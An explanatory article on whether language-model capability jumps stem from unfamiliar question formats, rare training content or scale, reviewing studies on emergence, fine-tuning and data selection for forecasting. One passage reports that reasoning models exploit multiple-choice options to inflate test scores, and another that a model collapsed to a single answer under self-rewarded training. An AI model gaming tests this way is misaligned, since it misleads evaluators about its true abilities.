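# Forecasting capability jumps caused by scarce training data rather than model scale

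## Capability jumps and what it means for data to be scarce

A capability jump is a sharp rise in what a language model can do that the results of smaller models gave little reason to expect. For example, small and somewhat larger models do equally badly at three-digit addition, but a still larger model gets many of the sums right. Researchers have argued about the cause since 2022. One explanation is that the material a model needs to learn the task is rare in its training text, so the model must either be very large or train on a little more of the relevant text.

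The dispute matters for safety as well as theory. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Developers and governments would have less time to prepare than if the ability emerged gradually.

### How a language model learns

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out at random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model picks up facts and grammar by learning to predict text from a very large corpus. It receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually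 came next. The pretraining loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better.

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to pretrain a model. It is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives its pretraining data as 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining compute was about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly 300 times as much as GPT-3.

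Many developers now add mid-training (also called annealing), a later stage of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of data. Material that is rare earlier in pretraining may no longer be rare in this stage. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines mid-training as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a stage under another name. After training on 10 trillion tokens of general text, the developers filtered the same corpus again with a much stricter quality threshold and trained for another trillion tokens on what remained.

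Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's parameters by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Brown and colleagues say such datasets usually contain thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Prompting does not change the parameters. In few-shot prompting, the user places some worked examples in the model's input (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments) and then poses a new case. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction.

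### The 2022 definition of emergence

Loss falls smoothly as models grow. A common formula, which Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, take as their starting point, is

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, L₀ the error that no amount of training removes, and the remaining letters constants that researchers fit to measurements. Nothing in it jumps.

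Performance on particular tasks is less orderly. The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of cases. Such an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. One case is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, and then scores rose sharply above chance with the 13-billion-parameter model, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The compute or pretraining loss at which this first happens is called the point of emergence. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, it came at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters on the same test, around five times the compute for GPT-3.

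Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability emerges "is not an immutable property of the ability" and that better data might lower it. They counted 14 tasks on which LaMDA and GPT-3, at 137 billion and 175 billion parameters, performed near chance while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, did better with less compute. PaLM's training data held more code and more languages than LaMDA's. PaLM also differed in design, for instance in splitting numbers into single digits. Testing these differences one at a time would have been too expensive, so nobody had isolated the effect of the data. Question answering in Persian seemed to need both PaLM's data and at least 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also cited earlier work on grammar, in which a model learned a rule once examples of it passed a certain frequency in the training text, with model size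 and compute held constant.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this definition the most used in the academic literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it, but notes the objection that the choice of scoring method may create the jumps. The definition is also loose. As CSET notes, its core sentence mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the original paper relies on both. Berti and colleagues favor a stricter test, in which the most convincing evidence that an ability is emergent is a compact mechanism inside the network that produces it. The clause about extrapolation matters most for forecasting, because the problem with a jump is that results from smaller models did not predict it.

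### Two meanings of data scarcity

People who worry about a shortage of training data usually mean that the world is running out of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projected that, if trends continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. It also estimated that the datasets used to train notable models had been growing by about 2.4 times a year. That shortage limits how far developers can scale up, which is a different subject from the one covered here.

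Capability jumps might be explained by a scarcity of one kind of material within the training corpus, even when the corpus as a whole is enormous. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, point out that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the pretraining tokens of OLMo 2, an open model family, while web pages supply over 95%. Languages are also unevenly represented. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, puts Chinese at 1.3% of global web content, although it has hundreds of millions of readers.

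Exposure frequency is how often a fact, format or skill occurs in the training data, as a share of the whole. Collecting more text of the same kind does not change it. If a developer doubles a corpus and keeps the same mixture, Wikipedia's share stays below 0.1%, but each item appears twice as many times.

Rarity also explains how a capability can jump while the loss curve stays smooth. If an item occurs once in a billion tokens, and learning it cuts the model's loss on that token by 10 units, a large drop, the average loss over all tokens falls by only a hundred-millionth of a unit. That change would be invisible on a chart of pretraining loss, but the score on a test made up entirely of such items could rise from zero to nearly perfect.

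### Rare formats, rare facts and rare skills

Training data may be scarce for a particular format, meaning the way a question is put or the form an answer must take. A person may know every capital in Europe and still do badly on a form that requires the answers as coded entries in a grid. Brown and colleagues make the same point about people asked for a table of world records in the 200-meter dash, who can't be sure which columns to include without seeing an example. For language models, the format is often the multiple-choice test, where the only acceptable answer is the letter of an option. A model that fails because the format is unfamiliar may already have the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

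A rare fact is one that few documents state, such as the birthplace of a little-known local politician. A model cannot work out such a fact by reasoning, so the statement must have appeared in its training data, probably more than once, and the model must have memorized it. Gu and colleagues studied this with invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so that they knew exactly how often each fact appeared.

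A rare skill is a procedure that works on new cases. For example, someone who can find the slope of a ramp from two measured points can do it for any ramp. Slope calculation is one of the tasks that Gu and colleagues mixed into training data. Another rare skill is reading the International Phonetic Alphabet, the notation dictionaries use to show how words sound, which was among the emergent tasks of 2022. The training examples need not include the test question, but they must be numerous and varied enough for the model to learn the rule and not merely the instances.

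The remedy depends on whether the model lacks a format, a fact or a skill. A few examples in the prompt might be enough to teach an unfamiliar format, but examples about other people will not reveal where a particular politician was born. A missing skill is between these cases, and how much data it takes has to be found by experiment. It can be hard to tell which of the three is missing. A model that fails at three-digit addition may lack the procedure, or it may have trouble with how the digits are split into tokens.

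### Why scale and exposure rise together

An item that occurs once per billion tokens appears 300 times in the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) mentions models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, where the item would appear up to 15,000 times. It would appear 33,000 times in the 33 trillion tokens used to train the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A larger training run therefore provides more exposures to an item even if the item's frequency in the data stays the same.

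Standard practice strengthens the link between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on more than 400 training runs, concluded that developers should double the training tokens each time they double the parameters. Since compute is proportional to the product of the two, a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and so ten times as many encounters with every item in the corpus. If an ability appears during this scaling, a chart that plots ability against compute cannot show whether the model needed the extra parameters or the extra encounters.

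Model size and training data are not completely confounded, which counts against the simplest version of the data explanation. Wei and colleagues note that many older model families used the same number of training examples at every size. GPT-3 was one of them, so its small and large versions saw a given item about equally often. Extra exposures therefore cannot explain its jump in arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, which came from something about size.

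Rarity may still have determined the model size at which the jump occurred. If larger models can learn an item from fewer or more widely spaced examples, then each model size has a threshold frequency below which the model does not learn the item. The item can therefore become learnable when the model grows, which lowers the threshold, or when the item appears more often in the data, which lets a smaller model learn it. Either change would look like a sudden gain in ability.

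DeepSeek trained its two models on nearly the same amount of data. The smaller has 284 billion parameters and saw 32 trillion tokens, while the larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and saw 33 trillion. The smaller model scores lower on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size, but it reaches comparable results on reasoning when given a larger budget for thinking before it answers. This suggests that parameters matter more for storing facts than for reasoning, but the evidence is limited because both models went through extensive further training after pretraining and nobody controlled what either had seen on any one topic.

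Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set model size and exposure frequency separately. Huang and colleagues planted invented tasks at chosen frequencies in the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Gu and colleagues found that the number of exposures and the share of the training text do not always correspond. When invented biographies made up a fifth of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The calculation with 300 and 15,000 exposures shows why scale and exposure are linked, but a large number of exposures does not guarantee learning.

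### The competing explanations

Four positions are in contention:

- **Rare formats.** The model already has the relevant knowledge, and the jump marks the point at which it learns to handle the way the test asks for it.
- **Rare facts and skills.** The content itself is uncommon in the training data, and the jump comes when the model has had enough exposure, for its size, to learn it.
- **Scale itself.** Larger models can learn and retain things that smaller ones cannot, even when both train on the same data for as long as anyone likes.
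- **Scoring or chance.** The jump comes from an all-or-nothing way of marking answers, or from luck in training, as when Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw identical models acquire the same ability at different times, or never, depending on their random starting values.

Model scale and scarce training data can both contribute to the same capability jump, but the two explanations lead forecasters to watch different things. A forecaster who thinks scale is decisive will track compute, which is fairly easy to estimate from outside a company, and expect a dangerous ability at roughly the model size implied by the trend. One who thinks scarcity is decisive will want to know what is in the training mixture, which companies seldom disclose in detail. If a developer kept its compute budget fixed but increased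 the share of text on some hazardous subject tenfold during mid-training, a forecaster who tracked only compute would see no change. Whether that would be a serious mistake, and so whether to watch compute, data or both, depends on how much of a jump each explanation can account for.

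## The case that jumps come from unfamiliar question formats

If small models cannot handle the format of a test, they score at chance no matter how much they have learned. Once a larger model can handle the format, its score rises on every subject in the test at once.

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each question has four options, that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and that it can turn a known answer into the right letter a share b of the time. If it guesses on all the rest, its expected score is

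score = 1/4 + (3/4) × k × b

A small model that knows 30% of the answers but cannot use the answer letters (b = 0) scores 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing. A larger model that knows 40% and always finds the right letter (b = 1) scores 55%. The larger model knows 10 points more but scores 30 points higher. On this view, the jump is a real change in the model, but in a general skill that has little to do with the subject of the test and that a developer could supply with data instead of scale.

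If an unfamiliar question format causes the jump, the jump should disappear when researchers ask the same questions without lettered options. It should also come at a smaller scale when they first train small models on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

### One question scored in two ways

*Fine-Tune on the Format First* (Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, 2025) gives the example of a question about which piece of home entertainment equipment requires cable, with the options radio shack, substation, cabinet, television and desk.

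In multiple-choice scoring, the model sees the question and all five options, labeled A to E. The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the five letters as the next token and takes the highest as its choice, so the model is right if it favors D. In cloze scoring, the model sees the question alone. The evaluator works out how probable each answer text would be as a continuation, and the model is right if "television" comes out ahead of the other four. If x is the question, s a letter and c an answer text, the two rules are:

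- **Multiple choice:** choose the s with the highest P(s | x, all options)
- **Cloze:** choose the c with the highest P(c | x)

Multiple choice requires the model to connect "television" with the letter D and then produce the letter, an extra step that researchers call symbol binding. Bunn and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter open model trained on 1 trillion tokens. They scored it both ways, then fine-tuned it on 32,000 multiple-choice questions from two other datasets and scored its letter answers again. The table gives accuracy in percent on five tests that were not in the fine-tuning data.

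| Test | Chance | Letters | Letters, with three worked examples | Cloze | Letters, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25.0 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 37.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 62.4 |

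Judged by its letter scores alone, the model would seem to know almost nothing about these subjects. Three worked examples in the prompt did not help, so a model this small apparently could not learn the format from its input. Results were similar on CopyColors, a synthetic test that isolates format handling. With four options, the model scored 31% by letter and 97% by cloze, and fine-tuning raised its letter score to 100%.

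The researchers also scored ten versions of the model saved at intervals during pretraining. On ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, the letter and cloze scores stayed flat or moved erratically, while the scores after fine-tuning rose steadily. This means the model was improving throughout, although the usual tests barely showed it.

A low cloze score is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because cloze scoring has its own faults. A model may put most of its probability on a synonym that is not among the options, which leaves too little for the correct wording. The length of an answer also affects its probability, and an option such as "all of the above" makes no sense when the prompt leaves out the other options. On OpenBookQA, the cloze score is below chance even though the fine-tuned model does fairly well.

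Developers already adjust their evaluations for this problem. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, uses the cloze form for smaller pretrained models and the original multiple-choice form for larger ones that can handle it. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, which describes a competition on evaluating models early in training, reports that a cloze version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, gave informative learning curves where the standard version did not. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a separate set of easier evaluations for small models because a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, showed no improvement on the main set.

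### Older and newer models on the same tests

The most extensive evidence comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). The paper evaluated 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. All were base models, meaning pretrained models that had not been tuned to follow instructions.

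Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023 because developers began reporting a new kind of preparation around then. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote part of the data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering, and the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of this "training on the test task". It differs from leakage, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions has trained on the task of MMLU even if its training data included no MMLU questions.

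To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point of emergence on the logarithmic scale, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

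The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems with solutions. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and many that had scored at chance improved by ten points or more.

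The gap between newer and older models could disappear after fine-tuning because fine-tuning suits the older models better. To check, the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and left the older ones on standard settings, but still found no gap. They also tried to recreate the gap using only older models, by fine-tuning a copy of each and comparing the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups then received further fine-tuning, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

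These results don't separate the effect of the question format from everything else the fine-tuning data might teach. The experiment that comes closest to doing so uses ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators normally score both by cloze, and the newer models had no significant advantage when scored that way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice questions collected for MMLU again removed most of the lead, even though those questions came from different tests. When the researchers scored MMLU by cloze, the newer models' lead dropped from 6.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8.

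The same change of format also determines whether emergence appears. With cloze scoring, accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag rises gradually with compute. With lettered options, it stays near chance and then climbs sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, much as it does on MMLU. The climb is still sharp when measured with the Brier score, a continuous measure that some critics of emergence recommend. Since the models and questions are identical, the sharp rise on these two tests must come from the format.

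### How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

For MMLU and GSM8K, the researchers measured how the jump shifts as the older models get more practice. They paused fine-tuning at several stages and refitted the point of emergence at each one. They also fitted a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that this line accounts for.

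| Fine-tuning examples | MMLU: point of emergence (FLOP) | MMLU: R² of straight line | GSM8K: point of emergence (FLOP) | GSM8K: R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

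On MMLU, 64,000 examples reduce the compute at which the ability emerges by a factor of about 23, roughly from the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M, two models in the same open family. At the dataset's average example length, that is about 19 million tokens, whereas each Pythia model was pretrained on 300 billion. Adding less than 0.01% more tokens therefore had the same effect on the ability's first appearance as a 23-fold increase in compute. Other researchers base a forecasting method on this shift.

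The rising R² matters as much as the shift. Before fine-tuning, a straight line fitted to the small models' results would have predicted the large models' results poorly. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, a straight line accounts for 95% of the variation, so little remains of the unpredictability that defines an emergent ability.

The starting figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP deserves some caution, however, because every older model below it belongs to the Pythia family, based on compute calculated from each model's listed size and training tokens. Pythia's training corpus, a collection of curated datasets called the Pile, probably contains little that resembles a multiple-choice test. Before fine-tuning, even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, did no better than chance. The flat part of the curve may therefore reflect this one corpus as much as small models in general. This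 fits the data explanation well, since after fine-tuning the Pythia models follow the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. But it also means that other developers can't rely on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as a fixed threshold for MMLU.

### Whether the fine-tuning teaches more than format

Both 100,000 and 600,000 examples are a lot for learning to answer with a letter. If some of the fine-tuning data teaches the subject of the test, the shift in the point of emergence partly reflects new knowledge or skill, and a model that failed before fine-tuning may really have been unable to do the task.

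This objection is fairly weak for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the training questions supplied with MMLU are mostly reading comprehension, with the answer in an accompanying passage. A model can learn from them how to choose among options, but it will not learn much of the specialist knowledge that MMLU covers. The cloze results also suggest that the objection is weak.

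Performance also depends on details of the format such as the number of answer options. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, newer models led older ones by 3.6 points before fine-tuning and still led by 2.4 afterward. The fine-tuning questions mostly had four options, so the models had practiced naming A to D but hardly ever E to J. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, the lead after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Bunn and colleagues found a more extreme case on CopyColors, where a model fine-tuned on four-option questions from one dataset, SWAG, got 67% right with four options and 15% with ten.

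Unlike MMLU, GSM8K has no lettered options, so there is no cloze version to serve as a check. Its fine-tuning data consists of worked solutions to math problems, which could teach a model how to do the math as well as how to lay out an answer. The table gives some reason to suspect that the model is learning the math. The first 16,000 examples lower the point of emergence twelvefold on MMLU but only 2.4-fold on GSM8K, where it is still falling at 320,000. A model should learn a format fairly quickly but keep improving at a skill with practice. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

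Learning can be slow outside math too. When Bunn and colleagues varied the number of multiple-choice examples from 10 to about 50,000, accuracy on their test sets was still rising at the top of the range. Either a small model needs a great deal of practice to learn the format, or it learns something useful about the content even from unrelated multiple-choice questions.

Equal fine-tuning depends on another assumption, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state openly. Some models had more practice than others before the experiment, so the same extra amount makes them equal only if practice stops helping beyond a certain point and the fine-tuning takes every model past it. The researchers cite the disappearance of the gap as evidence that both conditions hold. This is reasonable for MMLU and GSM8K, but it doesn't settle whether they hold for harder tests. On the most difficult questions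 from MATH, a collection of competition problems, newer models' lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points. The researchers suggest that their examples contained too little of the mathematical notation in those questions, but the newer models might also just be better at difficult math.

### Results on newer models

Wang and Heckel used far less data. Both stages of their method use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. The first stage trains on a single question with a known answer, to teach the model the format. In the second, the model answers each test question many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. Training uses no outside solutions after the first question, so improvement has to come from what the model can already do.

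They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math, and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points in the published results, but the gap almost vanished after the two-stage training. A Llama 3.2 base model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, another set of math problems, while a version fine-tuned for reasoning scored 46.3% after the same training. These comparisons are a little uneven because many of the earlier scores come from other groups' papers and may reflect different prompts or settings.

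This is the best available evidence that weak math scores can also result from the question format. It does not quite settle the question about GSM8K, because the Qwen base model had already learned the skill from extensive math training. Only one group of models kept its lead throughout, the ones DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much stronger reasoning model R1. That training seems to have given them some ability that the base model lacked.

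The clinical results are closer to the situation that would worry a forecaster, a specialized test with no training set. The models had to name the underlying disease from a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, before the two-stage training and 42.3% after it. Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters reached about the level of human doctors. When Wang and Heckel left out the single labeled example for another small model, it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, which made its score meaningless.

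They also showed that ordinary fine-tuning is an imprecise way to measure a model's ability. When they fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16%. An evaluator who picks a poor dataset could still badly underestimate a model.

Nobody in this line of research has repeated the emergence measurement on the newest models. Wang and Heckel compared base models with their fine-tuned versions but did not measure the model size at which abilities emerge.

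Although unfamiliar formats make models look weaker than they are, a familiar format can inflate their scores. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models' results on 15 tests when they see the answer options before reasoning and when they don't. Models built for reasoning were especially good at working backward from the options or ruling out unlikely ones, and some scored much higher than they did on open-ended versions of the same questions. Tests of hazardous biological knowledge often use multiple choice too, so a model's score on one of them can be too high or too low.

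### What equal practice leaves unexplained

Unfamiliar formats do not fully explain the jumps, because when models get the same fine-tuning, accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K still rises with pretraining compute, though more linearly. Even after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the fitted point of emergence on MMLU is 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and models below it stay near chance.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 tests, fine-tuning each model on each test's training data before testing it. This raised the agreement between the tests' rankings of the models from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical order. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and for 93% within a single model family.

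That factor appears to be closely related to how well a model predicts text in general. Base models that predicted text better before fine-tuning also tended to do better on the tests afterward. Since prediction improves smoothly with scale, this is what we would expect if scale gradually increases a broad capacity, and differences in practice make that capacity visible on some tests earlier than on others. But fine-tuning on each test's own data teaches both format and content, so we can't tell from this result how much of the disagreement came from format alone.

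### Matching pretraining data to the test

A developer can also supply the relevant material during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. This method ranks web documents by their similarity to example questions from chosen tests, using the tests' training portions where these exist, and by default keeps the top 10% of the text. The researchers trained more than 500 models with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, using BETR and several alternatives.

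On average, models trained on the matched data needed 4.7 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as models trained on unfiltered data, and 1.8 to 2.8 times less than models trained on data from strong existing filters. The reduction varied greatly by test. On one of the two collections of web text, matching cut the compute needed by a factor of 10.4 for ARC-Easy and 5.2 for MMLU, but only 1.8 for Winogrande, a test of language understanding. The researchers suggest that matching helps most when the relevant information is in particular documents and least when the ability depends on language in general.

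MMLU scores depended heavily on which test the training data was filtered to match. The researchers trained several models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each (about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP), selecting the data for each to match a different test. The model whose data matched MMLU scored 53.0% on it. The model matched to HellaSwag scored 28.7%, and the one matched to Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scored 26.2%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Since the models had the same size and training compute, the choice of data determined whether they scored well above chance.

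Question format does not seem to be the main reason for the jump in MMLU scores. HellaSwag, like MMLU, has four possible answers to each question, yet data matched to it barely raised the MMLU score. Data matched to TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers, raised the score to 42.2%, and data matched to SciQ, a science test, raised it to 47.6%. This suggests that subject matter had more effect than format, although web pages resembling trivia or science questions might include quizzes, which would also teach some of the format.

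Models trained on data selected to match ten standard tests did best on those tests, but on 39 others they did worse than models trained on data chosen by an existing general-purpose filter or by a version of BETR aimed at the wider set. The study covers only English text, and the researchers did not check whether the gains last after fine-tuning.

How selective the data should be depends on how much compute the developer has. At 10²⁰ FLOP, models did best on the top 3% of the text. At around 10²² FLOP the best share was 10%, and the fitted curves put it at 30% by 10²³ FLOP. The researchers summarize the trend as

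F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of text to keep and C is training compute, so that ten thousand times the compute calls for ten times the share. The formula applies when developers increase model size and training tokens together. When they train a model of fixed size for longer, the best share grows much more slowly, which suggests that the size of the model matters and not only the amount of text it has seen.

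This fits the idea of a threshold frequency that falls as models grow. A capability that emerges only in large models when they are trained on ordinary web text may therefore emerge in a much smaller model trained on well-chosen documents, whether the capability depends on a format, a fact or a skill.

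## The case that jumps come from rarely seen facts and skills

Practice with a question format cannot help a model that never learned the answer. If small models fail a test because its content is rare in their training text, their accuracy should depend on how often that content appears. It should also improve when a developer adds more of that content without making the model larger. Researchers looked for the link with frequency before they tested the effect of adding data, because counting words in an existing corpus costs far less than training new models.

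### Accuracy and frequency

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied arithmetic in three open models with 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters. All three were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in their training data. They asked the models for products such as 23 × 18, with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50, and compared accuracy between the most frequent 10% of first numbers and the least frequent 10%.

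A model that had learned a general procedure for multiplication should do about equally well on frequent and infrequent numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model got 35.9% of the products right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on frequent numbers than on infrequent ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points. The smaller models did well only on frequent numbers. Even the infrequent numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

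The gap between common and rare numbers disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight worked examples, the model got 99.6% of these right regardless of how common the numbers were. Once a model can apply a rule reliably, the frequency of the numbers may stop mattering.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best early evidence for facts. The researchers took thousands of trivia questions and searched 2.1 terabytes of text for documents relevant to each one, using software that recognizes the names of people, places and things. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data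 held around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it held ten thousand.

Model size also mattered. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. But the document counts are noisy. When the researchers checked one document by hand for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

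Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that match images to captions or generate images from text. They estimated how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training datasets. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. On 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, image-recognition models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test, though the drop was smaller for higher-capacity models.

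None of these curves contains a jump, but all of them are averages. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, grouped together all questions with 10 to 100 relevant documents. If each fact is learned suddenly but at a different threshold, the average will rise gradually. It would also rise gradually if there were no thresholds. These studies show that frequency matters, but they can't show whether any one fact is learned suddenly.

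### Whether frequent items are simply easier

Frequency and difficulty may be correlated, since numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in text and also easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues say that they make no causal claim and that there may be factors they did not rule out.

In one test of this objection, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered the same kind of questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This makes it unlikely that rare questions are harder to understand. However, the passages about rare subjects were also shorter, which may have made the answers easier to find, and the test measured finding an answer in a passage rather than remembering it.

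In the second test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had originally had few, because the first model had done badly on those too.

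This is good evidence that the documents cause the ability to answer, but weaker evidence about how many documents a model needs, since the experiment removed all of them at once.

To check their result, Udandarao and colleagues took a training set of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and found the same trend. They also found it in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a deliberately different mix of concepts. If common concepts were merely easier to recognize, changing which concepts are common should have weakened the trend.

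Forecasts that ignore the training mixture could be far too pessimistic about rare facts. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rises linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and calculated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Both figures assume that the data stays the same. Supplying the missing fact is far easier, and when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt, models no longer did poorly on the rare questions.

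### What newer corpus studies add

Rare knowledge is still a problem for language models, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the many methods proposed for dealing with it. Methods for tracing abilities to training data have also become more precise. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) searches a corpus for pairs of phrases that link a task's inputs to its outputs. These pairs are better evidence of relevant training than single words.

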